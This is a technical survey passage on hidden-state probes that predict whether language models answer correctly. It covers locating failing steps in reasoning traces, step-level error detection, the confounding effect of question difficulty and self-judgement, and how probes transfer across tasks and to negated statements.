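Gnosis, like many of the probes described so far, is trained on one label per response, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets three problems wrong. The first was too hard for it from the start and needs a stronger model. In the second, the model was on course until it made a sign error halfway through and never recovered, so the remedy is to return to the point before the error. In the third, another attempt would probably have succeeded. All three traces get the same label, although they need different remedies.

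Subhnil and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B show which kind of failure occurred and at which step. On their hard mathematics problems, about 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's ended in a wrong answer.

### Three kinds of failure

The researchers split each trace at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. A prefix is the problem together with the steps up to some point. Its value is the chance that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there:

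V(t) = P(correct final answer | problem and steps 1 to t)

Rollouts estimate this value. If two of eight rollouts from a prefix succeed, its rollout rate is 0.25.

The value can fall and then rise again, for example when the model makes a mistake and notices it. The definition of the failing step therefore uses the best value at the current point or anywhere later in the trace:

V\*(t) = max(V(t), V(t + 1), …, V(T))

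Here T is the last step. This best reachable value can't rise as the trace goes on. The failing step is the first where this value is 0.1 or less.

Here is an invented trace of six steps, with eight rollouts from each prefix:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful rollouts | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout rate | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
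| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

No rollout started after step 3 succeeded, but two started after step 4 did, so the trace was still recoverable at step 3. The best reachable value drops to 0 at step 5, so step 5 is the failing step. An earlier rule picks the first step with the lowest estimated value, here step 3. On the real traces, the two rules chose the same step 15% of the time for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

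We call a trace like this one, whose best reachable value falls to 0.1 or less partway through, derailed (the paper's term is PIT). If the value had been 0.1 or less at step 0, the trace would be a capability gap. If two rollouts had succeeded after step 6, the value would never have fallen to 0.1, and the trace would be a near miss.

The label "capability gap" may be too strong for some of these traces. The rollouts had only about a quarter of the original traces' token limit, so the model might have solved some of the problems with more tokens.

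### Which failures does a correctness probe miss?

The main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the steps so far. Subhnil and colleagues trained it to predict the final label at every step. On new problems, its AUROC at the last step was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A text baseline using eleven features, such as how often the trace includes checking or backtracking, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was too consistent to be chance, but the researchers had decided in advance to require a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

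They then counted how many wrong traces the probe missed, meaning that it gave them a score of at least 0.5:

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff of 0.5. When 83% of traces are right, a calibrated probe seldom outputs a score below that. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

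The difference between derailed traces and near misses doesn't depend on the cutoff. For the 8B model, the probe scored a random derailed trace above a random near miss 76% of the time. After adjusting for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start, miss rates still differed by 12 percentage points for the 8B model and 4 for the 4B model.

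So the probe is worse at catching errors that the model can no longer fix by continuing. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that in a derailed trace the model has settled on a wrong answer, while in a near miss it could still reach a right or wrong answer and its hidden states reflect that uncertainty.

A second probe read the same hidden states but was trained to predict the rollout rates of wrong traces. It gave the opposite order, scoring a derailed trace above a near miss only 40% of the time for the 8B model and 36% for the 4B model. The training targets probably explain this, because by definition a near miss still has a rollout rate above 0.1 at the end and a derailed trace does not. But the two probes also differed in their attention, the weight they gave each step and the length of training. Probes can evidently produce either order from the same hidden states, so a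 probe's ranking of failures can't be taken as the model's own estimate of how badly it has gone wrong.

Neither miss rates nor ordinary hidden states separated capability gaps from derailed traces well. For the 8B model, a classifier on the hidden states of one wrong trace per problem had an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.67 of the best baseline without hidden states. Transcoders, which represent a feed-forward network's computation as a large set of mostly inactive features, did better, with an AUROC of 0.72.

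### A rule that knows only the length

Failing steps tend to come late. The median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A probe could therefore look successful just by guessing a late step, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that does exactly that:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps, and f is a single number fitted on other problems. For a trace of 21 steps and f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step.

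| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4B, probe trained on the failing step, 2,289 traces | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, same design, a separate set of rollout labels, 818 traces | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, probe trained on rollout rates, about 2,900 traces per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

For the 4B model, none of the 15 training runs summarized in the first two rows did better than the length rule, although the average differences were small enough to be due to chance. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only the probe trained on rollout rates, and it did worse than the length rule in every run.

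Some results hint at a weak signal. The average of five of the 4B probes scored 2.6 points higher than the rule under one of two training settings, and single probes gave a different answer from the rule on about a third of the traces. The ordinary correctness probe's score was also lower at the failing step than at other steps, by 0.035 for the 8B model, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position in the trace.

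Rollouts locate the failing step much more accurately. A search that tests every second step and then narrows down the interval came within two steps of the failing step for 80% of the 4B traces, using rollouts from 6.6 prefixes per trace. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same rollouts that defined the failing steps.

### Does the prefix contain the answer?

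A monitor that runs while the model is writing has a further problem, because which step counts as the failing one depends on what happens later. Suppose one in twelve continuations of a prefix leads to a point with a value of 0.6, and the other eleven lead to a value of 0. The value of the prefix is then 0.6/12 = 0.05.

Two traces can share this prefix and both end in a wrong answer. One later passes through the promising point, so its best reachable value at the prefix is 0.6 and it is not yet lost. The other takes one of the hopeless paths, so its best reachable value there is 0.05 and it is already lost. A probe that reads only the prefix gets identical hidden states in both cases, so it can estimate the average best reachable value but cannot distinguish the two traces, even with different training labels or a larger network.

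Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a probe can recover the best reachable value exactly from the prefix only if the prefix already determines it. A probe trained on final labels instead learns, at best, V(t), the chance of success from the current point. It can do this only if the hidden states it reads retain all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

This argument doesn't explain the results in the table above. Those probes read completed traces, so their input included the later steps, and they still did no better than the length rule. The researchers also didn't measure how much the best reachable value varies among traces with the same prefix. If that value hardly varies, the limit has little practical effect.

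### Is there a single step to find?

Noisy labels are a more likely cause of the failure, and the one that Subhnil and colleagues favour. Suppose the true value of a prefix is 0.05, so it should count as lost. The chance that at least one of eight independent rollouts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

One success in eight rollouts gives a rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. Such a prefix would therefore count as recoverable about a third of the time, and the failing step would be marked later. The researchers used 16 rollouts at some prefixes to reduce this noise, but 84 of 815 derailed traces still got a different failure type when labelled a second time.

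In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many rollouts it takes to detect a change in value between one prefix and the next. For a reliable test (80% power), the number needed at each prefix is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

μ is the success rate and δ is the size of the change. For a change of 0.05 around a success rate of 0.5, n is about 1,600. With 16 rollouts at each prefix, they could confirm only 2% to 24% of the changes between neighbouring prefixes, depending on the model.

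Larger falls over many steps were easier to see. In one trace by Qwen3-14B, the rollout rate fell from 0.89 to 0.19, yet no change between neighbouring prefixes could be distinguished from noise. The decline in that trace seems to have been gradual. Subhnil and colleagues also found that the best reachable value was usually already low just before the failing step. In many traces, the "failing step" may therefore be where a slow decline crosses 0.1, in which case a probe would have no sharp drop to detect.

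### Judging each step on its own

Probes do better at judging whether a given step is correct. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (fewer than 10 million parameters) to do this from the hidden states of a frozen model at every layer. The probe combines the states of all the tokens in a step and gives the step one score.

The training data came from about 10,800 mathematics problems, with three solutions to each. DeepSeek-R1 was given the reference answer and labelled every step as right or wrong. In another version, the model that wrote the solutions labelled them itself. The paper gives the cost of DeepSeek-R1's labels as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.

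The main baselines were process reward models, language models trained to score each step from the text. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning with thinking mode off. Higher is better, but the chance level depends on how common wrong steps are, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
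|---|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ReProbe, the model's own labels | 0.50 | 0.67 |

ReProbe roughly matched the best process reward model on mathematics and beat it on the other tasks, which neither had been trained on. For language models in thinking mode, Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. ReProbe's overall score was then slightly higher than the best reward model's for Qwen3-1.7B (0.45 against 0.43) and slightly lower for Qwen3-32B (0.59 against 0.61).

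A linear probe on single tokens scored much lower than ReProbe, by 0.12 on average. Judging reasoning steps therefore seems to need a more flexible classifier than judging short answers.

The scores can also guide a search. In beam search, the model keeps five partial solutions, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five highest-scoring results. Across seven test sets, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.6% accuracy using beam search with the best version of ReProbe, 71.6% using it with the better of two reward models, and 67.6% in a single attempt. But the four versions of ReProbe ranged from 70.0% to 76.6%, so its advantage over the reward model depends on the version. On MATH, every beam search in the study scored below the single attempt's 92.4%.

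### How both results can be right

A step can be invalid without making the reasoning fail, as when the model in the earlier counting example wrote 53 and then corrected it to 47. Reasoning can also fail when every step is valid, for example if the model chooses a valid substitution that leads to an integral it can't solve. The evidence that a step is invalid is in that step and the text before it, but whether the reasoning fails also depends on what the model can do next.

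*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) generated new continuations of failed traces, starting from the last valid segment before the reasoning went wrong. For some traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, but for others none did, which suggests that in those cases the model was already unlikely to succeed before its first visible mistake.

Finding the first invalid step is easier than finding the point of no return. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked for the first invalid step in how hidden states change from one step to the next. Their probe beat other probes on data similar to its training data. The version that works without labels did not transfer reliably to other models and datasets.

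The two main studies also differ in the length of the reasoning they tested. In the ReProbe tests, Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH problems averaged 204 tokens, about half the minimum length of a single step in the study by Subhnil and colleagues. Ni and colleagues found that the last token of a step was the most informative one about 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues often read an earlier token by mistake, so they may have missed part of the signal.

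However, ReProbe's scores don't prove that it can locate errors within a trace. They pool steps from many problems, and the study has no baseline for difficulty or a step's position. Xiong and colleagues found that methods that work well for separating good steps from bad ones across problems may do much worse at choosing between steps that continue the same prefix. The gains from beam search are better evidence, because the competing steps belong to the same problem.

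Training on direct comparisons between steps from the same prefix seems to help. Xiong and colleagues gave the model an adapter that accepts or rejects each new step. This raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on five sets of contest problems from 54.5% to 64.6%, with 21% more tokens. Without those comparisons, accuracy was 58.5%. Like the LoRA probes for long texts, this adapter isn't strictly a correctness probe.

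It may also be possible to repair a trace without knowing where it failed. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, trained a small network to choose a paragraph break where a failed trace could be cut, so that the model could continue from there with a new instruction. The network's input was the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a separate and much smaller model. Its choices led to more correct answers than cutting at random or starting again. This is easier than finding the failed step, because any cut that leaves a usable prefix will do, and half of the failed traces had at most five places to cut. Part of the benefit probably came from the new instruction to solve the problem concisely, since one of the four models often ran out of tokens before it could answer.

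## Does the probe read self-knowledge, or how hard the question is?

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy for a model, which gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A probe detects only which kind a question is, and gives every easy question the same high score and every hard one the same low score. Of the correct answers, 90% come from easy questions, and of the wrong answers, 90% come from hard ones. The probe's AUROC is therefore:

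0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The bracket covers ties, which count half. If we compare only answers to the same question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example and recommends reporting the average within-question AUROC separately.

A question may be difficult for nearly every model, or just for this one because of gaps in what it learned. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes picked up some of this model-specific difficulty, since they predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. But another model that reads the same question might predict those failures equally well. A model has privileged knowledge only if its own hidden states contain information about its correctness that no other model reading the question could supply.

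A pre-generation probe uses the same hidden state whichever answer follows, so it can't do better than chance (0.5) at telling a question's correct answers from its wrong ones. To find out whether such a probe picks up information only the model has, researchers have to compare it with predictors that have no access to the model's hidden states. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the questions inflate many reported results, and that the model's own awareness contributes much less once researchers control for those cues.

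### Can another model's hidden states predict success as well?

Ashuach and colleagues had several models read the same questions. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they trained a self-probe on that model's own hidden states and outside probes on the hidden states of the other models.

The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, plus an embedding model used only for outside probes. The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The first three datasets test factual knowledge and the last two test mathematics.

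| Dataset | Gemma, all questions | Llama, all | Qwen, all | Gemma, disagreements | Llama, disagreements | Qwen, disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.002 | −0.005 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| HotpotQA | 0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
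| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.035 | 0.012 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had a reliable advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models would succeed. The advantage may therefore come from Gemma representing questions better, rather than from self-knowledge.

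A tie on the full test sets doesn't rule out privileged knowledge, because the models had the same result (both right or both wrong) on 72% to 83% of the questions. Suppose two models each get half the questions right and have the same result on 80% of all questions, and a probe on each model's hidden states predicts that model's success perfectly. The second model's probe would then predict the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.80, without access to the first model's hidden states.

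Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, while still training them on all questions. On the factual questions in this set, every self-probe beat the best outside probe, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The paper describes this advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. On the mathematics questions, the self-probes still had no consistent advantage.

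The percentages in the paper imply that even the self-probes were close to guessing on the factual disagreements, with AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57. The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example with two models, the second model's probe would be wrong about every disagreement and have an AUROC of 0. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from outside probes that follow the wrong model's knowledge. That still requires each model's hidden states to contain something specific to that model, so the result is evidence of privileged knowledge, but it doesn't mean that a self-probe will be 5% better in ordinary use.

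Averaging over layers makes the gap look smaller, because the gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network. In another comparison, which used each model's best layer and added Qwen3-32B as an outside reader, the three models' advantage on factual disagreements was 0.030 to 0.081.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage on factual questions comes from memory. Each model has learned a different set of facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any capable reader can see. When they reduced each question to its names and nouns, much of the predictive performance remained on the factual questions and MATH, but not on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems. Familiarity with the subject therefore seems to explain much of what the probes detect on factual questions.

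These probes read only the question, so the study doesn't test whether a model has privileged knowledge about an answer it has already written. Obeso and colleagues and Ghasemabadi and Niu ran tests on finished text. In those tests, reading the states of the model that wrote the text, instead of another model's, raised AUROC by at most 0.04.

### Recalling something is different from being right

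If the private signal comes from memory, a probe may detect that the model has recalled something, but not whether it is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model answer where he taught law but misleads it about where he was born.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can catch such mistakes. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. Whenever a model was wrong, they ran it again with attention to the subject's name blocked and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the subject. They called other errors unassociated, as when a model that has learned nothing about a person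 names a plausible city.

They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs. Popularity is the subject's average monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe at last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
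| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, which use no information from the model, came within 0.08 of the probe on unassociated errors. Most of the probe's success there could come from recognising obscure subjects. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless, while the probe was still better than chance. So the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond familiarity, but much less than the AUROCs above 0.9 suggest.

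Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that resemble correct answers by one internal measure, so it is unsurprising that other internal measures also distinguish them poorly from correct answers. The probe also read only the last layer, which is often not the best one for short answers.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular group of subjects. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a probe will miss more errors in ordinary use than on a test full of obscure ones.

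### Two answers to the same question

Once a model has started to write, researchers can compare its correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Zhou and colleagues did this with four measures of token confidence in five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In all 20 combinations of model and measure, confidence was better at separating questions with high and low success rates than at separating right and wrong answers to the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, all four measures were near chance at the second task.

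Zhou and colleagues also found that information about difficulty is available early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They didn't test hidden states, but if hidden states follow the same pattern, a probe that does well after a few tokens of reasoning is probably detecting mostly difficulty.

Kirin ran a within-question test on the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each short logic puzzle, the model had to use a list of facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

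In earlier tests, a low token limit distorted some labels, and many responses included their conclusion before the cut. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens of each response, and used only responses with no answer in those tokens. In the main test, it labeled each response by the model's first final answer.

Difficulty explained much of the result across questions. In a first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, but prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required gave 0.686 alone. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. A baseline of token confidence and six facts about the question reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, with a 95% interval for the increase from −0.006 to 0.109. Hidden states may therefore add information to the baseline across questions, but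 the interval includes zero, so the test can't establish that they do.

The within-question results were clearer for this model and task. The table shows how often the probe scored the correct answer higher, where chance is 50%.

| Model and task | Pairs of answers | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, first set | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, second set (held out) | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
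| Ouro-RLTT, school mathematics | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

Question difficulty can't explain the 74%, because both answers in each pair are to the same question. But the 73 pairs come from only 43 questions, and the results on school mathematics and on a related model were unclear.

The logic result also doesn't require hidden states. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. Across questions in the first set, a fine-tuned text model, DeBERTa-v3-large, had an AUROC of 0.770, about the same as the probe. That comparison is sensitive to labelling, though, because DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last.

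Both readers may be detecting haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of these pairs but only 52% of the others. The first 48 tokens may therefore show that the model is about to answer too quickly. This is information about the attempt and not just the question, but someone reading the text could notice it too.

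Other within-question tests, on short factual answers, have also found a signal. Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked answers to the same question better than output scores did, and the methods tested by Sharma and colleagues still reached AUROCs of up to 0.88. So probes can detect more than question difficulty, though how much more depends on the task and on how much of the answer they are given.

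### Does the probe follow the model's own opinion?

Even among answers to the same question, a probe might detect whether the model believes its answer instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where they conflict.

Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept the pairs where both judgements were confident.

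Lu computed the probe's direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the incorrect answers from that of the correct ones, without using the model's judgements. If the probe tracked correctness, it would score a right answer that the model rejects above a wrong answer that the model endorses. In all eight tests where Lu took the direction from one subject and applied it to the other, the probe tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

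Lu selected cases where the model's judgement was wrong, so any signal that overlaps with that judgement will perform poorly on them. The study doesn't estimate how common such cases are. But the direction could still have ranked these answers at chance or better, and instead it tracked the model's judgement. A high AUROC on ordinary data, where the model's judgement is mostly correct, would not have revealed this.

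*Auditing the Judge* (2026) suggests that a probe captures more information about correctness than we get by asking the model. Within each of MATH's five difficulty levels, it compared a probe with the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked if its answer was right. Across three models, the probe's AUROC was higher in all 15 groups, by 0.021 to 0.188, although the share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. At the hardest level, the lead was 0.045 to 0.154.

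Problems within a level still vary in difficulty, so this isn't a within-question test, but it shows that the probe's advantage over asking the model isn't limited to easy problems. The two studies are compatible if a probe and the model's "Yes" or "No" draw on much the same assessment, but the probe captures it more accurately.

### What do hidden states add to other signals?

Most studies report how well a probe does by itself. If you already have the text and the token probabilities, it is more useful to know how much adding hidden states improves the prediction. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on a model's architecture and training.

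*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a stronger baseline that combined the text of the question and answer, the answer's length and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. One task was to name the catalogue identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

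| Task and model | Other signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states alone scored highest on the identifier task, but they also added the least there. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier the model had named already reached 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier may have memorised which ones were fake.

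There was so little room for improvement that the gains of 0.002 and 0.004 close about 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, compared with 16% and 24% on the multiple-choice questions. The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

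The main alternative explanation for a pre-generation probe's success is that it uses cues in the question's text. To control for this, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained four classifiers on the words and other features of each question and counted only a probe's lead over the best of them. This control matters when a test combines well-known facts with events after the model's training data ends, because a probe can then succeed by detecting a recent year. Kazei's test of 784 questions therefore also includes obscure older facts.

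On that test, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best text classifier, but on the obscure facts alone it was 2.5 points less accurate. Kazei reported the result from the best of 29 layers, and that selection alone can create a lead of a point or two, so these results aren't clear evidence that the hidden states added anything.

Refusals were much easier to predict. The probe separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the text classifiers for Qwen3-1.7B, and 16.3 points better for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei argues that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the hidden states must represent it before the model starts writing. Whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world, and the model may not represent that.

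Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, its correctness probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points. The lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Most of Llama's lead remained when Kazei left out refusals. Kazei suspects the lead comes from Llama's training, which included examples that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

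This lead may not come from privileged knowledge. A classifier trained on the words of about 800 questions can't detect how famous each person is, but many language models can. The self-probe for the related Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over other models' probes on Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets. Running the same comparison on Llama 3.2 3B would show how much of the 24.9 points an outside model could recover.

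On multiple-choice questions, a model's output may predict correctness better than its hidden states do. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, used 50 labelled questions to find the direction given by the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. They tested this direction on 12 models and three sets of knowledge questions. In all 36 combinations, it did worse than the best score based on the probabilities of the answer letters, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

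When they instead scored the output by the probability of each option's text, the direction did better than the output in 34 of the 36 combinations. Whether hidden states seem to contain more knowledge than the output thus depends a lot on how researchers score the output. This may also be why Gekhman and colleagues found such a large advantage for probes. They used open questions, which have no answer letters, and trained on 2,000 questions instead of 50.

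TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, gave the opposite result. The direction beat the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers without the questions was 96% as accurate. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from information about whether the answer's text is true, which the outputs of larger models come to reflect equally well. A model can have this information without knowing anything about itself.

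### Is the same signal cheaper to read inside?

A probe can be worth using even if the text contains the same information, because running a probe takes much less compute than reading the text with a second language model. Kirin calls hidden states a convenient place to read the information, but not the only one.

How much this saves depends on the reader it replaces. The word-based classifier that matched Kirin's probe within questions takes almost no compute to run and works on closed models.

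A probe can also give its score early. Kirin's probe needed 48 tokens, whereas measuring agreement among samples requires several finished answers. But once four answers were finished, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included their agreement, length and token confidence.

A probe that measures only question difficulty is still useful. The one in the opening example, with its AUROC of 0.90, would be a good guide to which questions need a stronger model or a human check, but it would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

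## Does a probe trained on one task work on another?

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one task and test it on another without retraining. Transfer matters in practice because labels are expensive and users ask questions that no training set covers. The results are also evidence about what the probe has learned. A probe that only recognises trivia about obscure people should fail on arithmetic, while one that detects a general signal of correctness should work on both.

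Part of the disagreement about transfer comes from comparing probes against different baselines. For example, a probe trained on trivia might have an AUROC of 0.65 on arithmetic, which is better than chance. But if a probe trained on arithmetic reaches 0.90, most of the available signal hasn't transferred. And if token confidence reaches 0.70 with no training, there is little reason to use the trivia probe on arithmetic.

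### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics missing from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it for Meta's LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

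| Training data and test | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other topics; tested on science facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Other topics; tested on negated science facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| All topics plus negated company statements; tested on negated science facts | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |

The classifier's 37% accuracy on negated sentences is worse than guessing, so it tended to label them backwards. It may have learned to detect whether a sentence links things that belong together. For example, "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false, but it links the earth with the sun just as the true version does.

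Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that can stand in for truth, such as being widely believed or easy to check online. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed, so more data of the same kind won't separate truth from wide belief.

Probes trained with contrast-consistent search on pairs of statements and their negations reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect the negation.

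In 2024, *Truth is Universal* proposed using two directions, one that indicates truth in all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated, and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between these directions changes with depth. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of 32, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

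Reading from a layer that is too early can therefore cause the failure, but it doesn't explain the results in the table above, where all three layers are near the end of the network. LLaMA 30B was an older model, and the statements about science were more varied than those about cities.

### Does transfer add anything to token confidence?

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between all ten of their datasets, and most AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B were above 0.5. Their method favored high AUROCs in two ways. They used the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset, and they counted an AUROC of 0.45 as 0.55, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative. But a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores, and this rule also makes random variation around 0.5 look like transfer.

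Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely predicted correctness on a new task better than the lowest token probability in the exact answer did. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Probes trained on trivia also transferred to arithmetic better than probes trained on arithmetic did to trivia, for reasons that remain unclear.

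This comparison shows that a transferred probe is rarely worth using instead of token confidence. The two may still contain different information, because signals with equal AUROCs can make different mistakes. Combining them and checking whether the AUROC rises would test this.

### Do different tasks have different directions?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, so researchers can compare two probes by the angle between their weights. Cosine similarity measures this:

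cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. For the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96.

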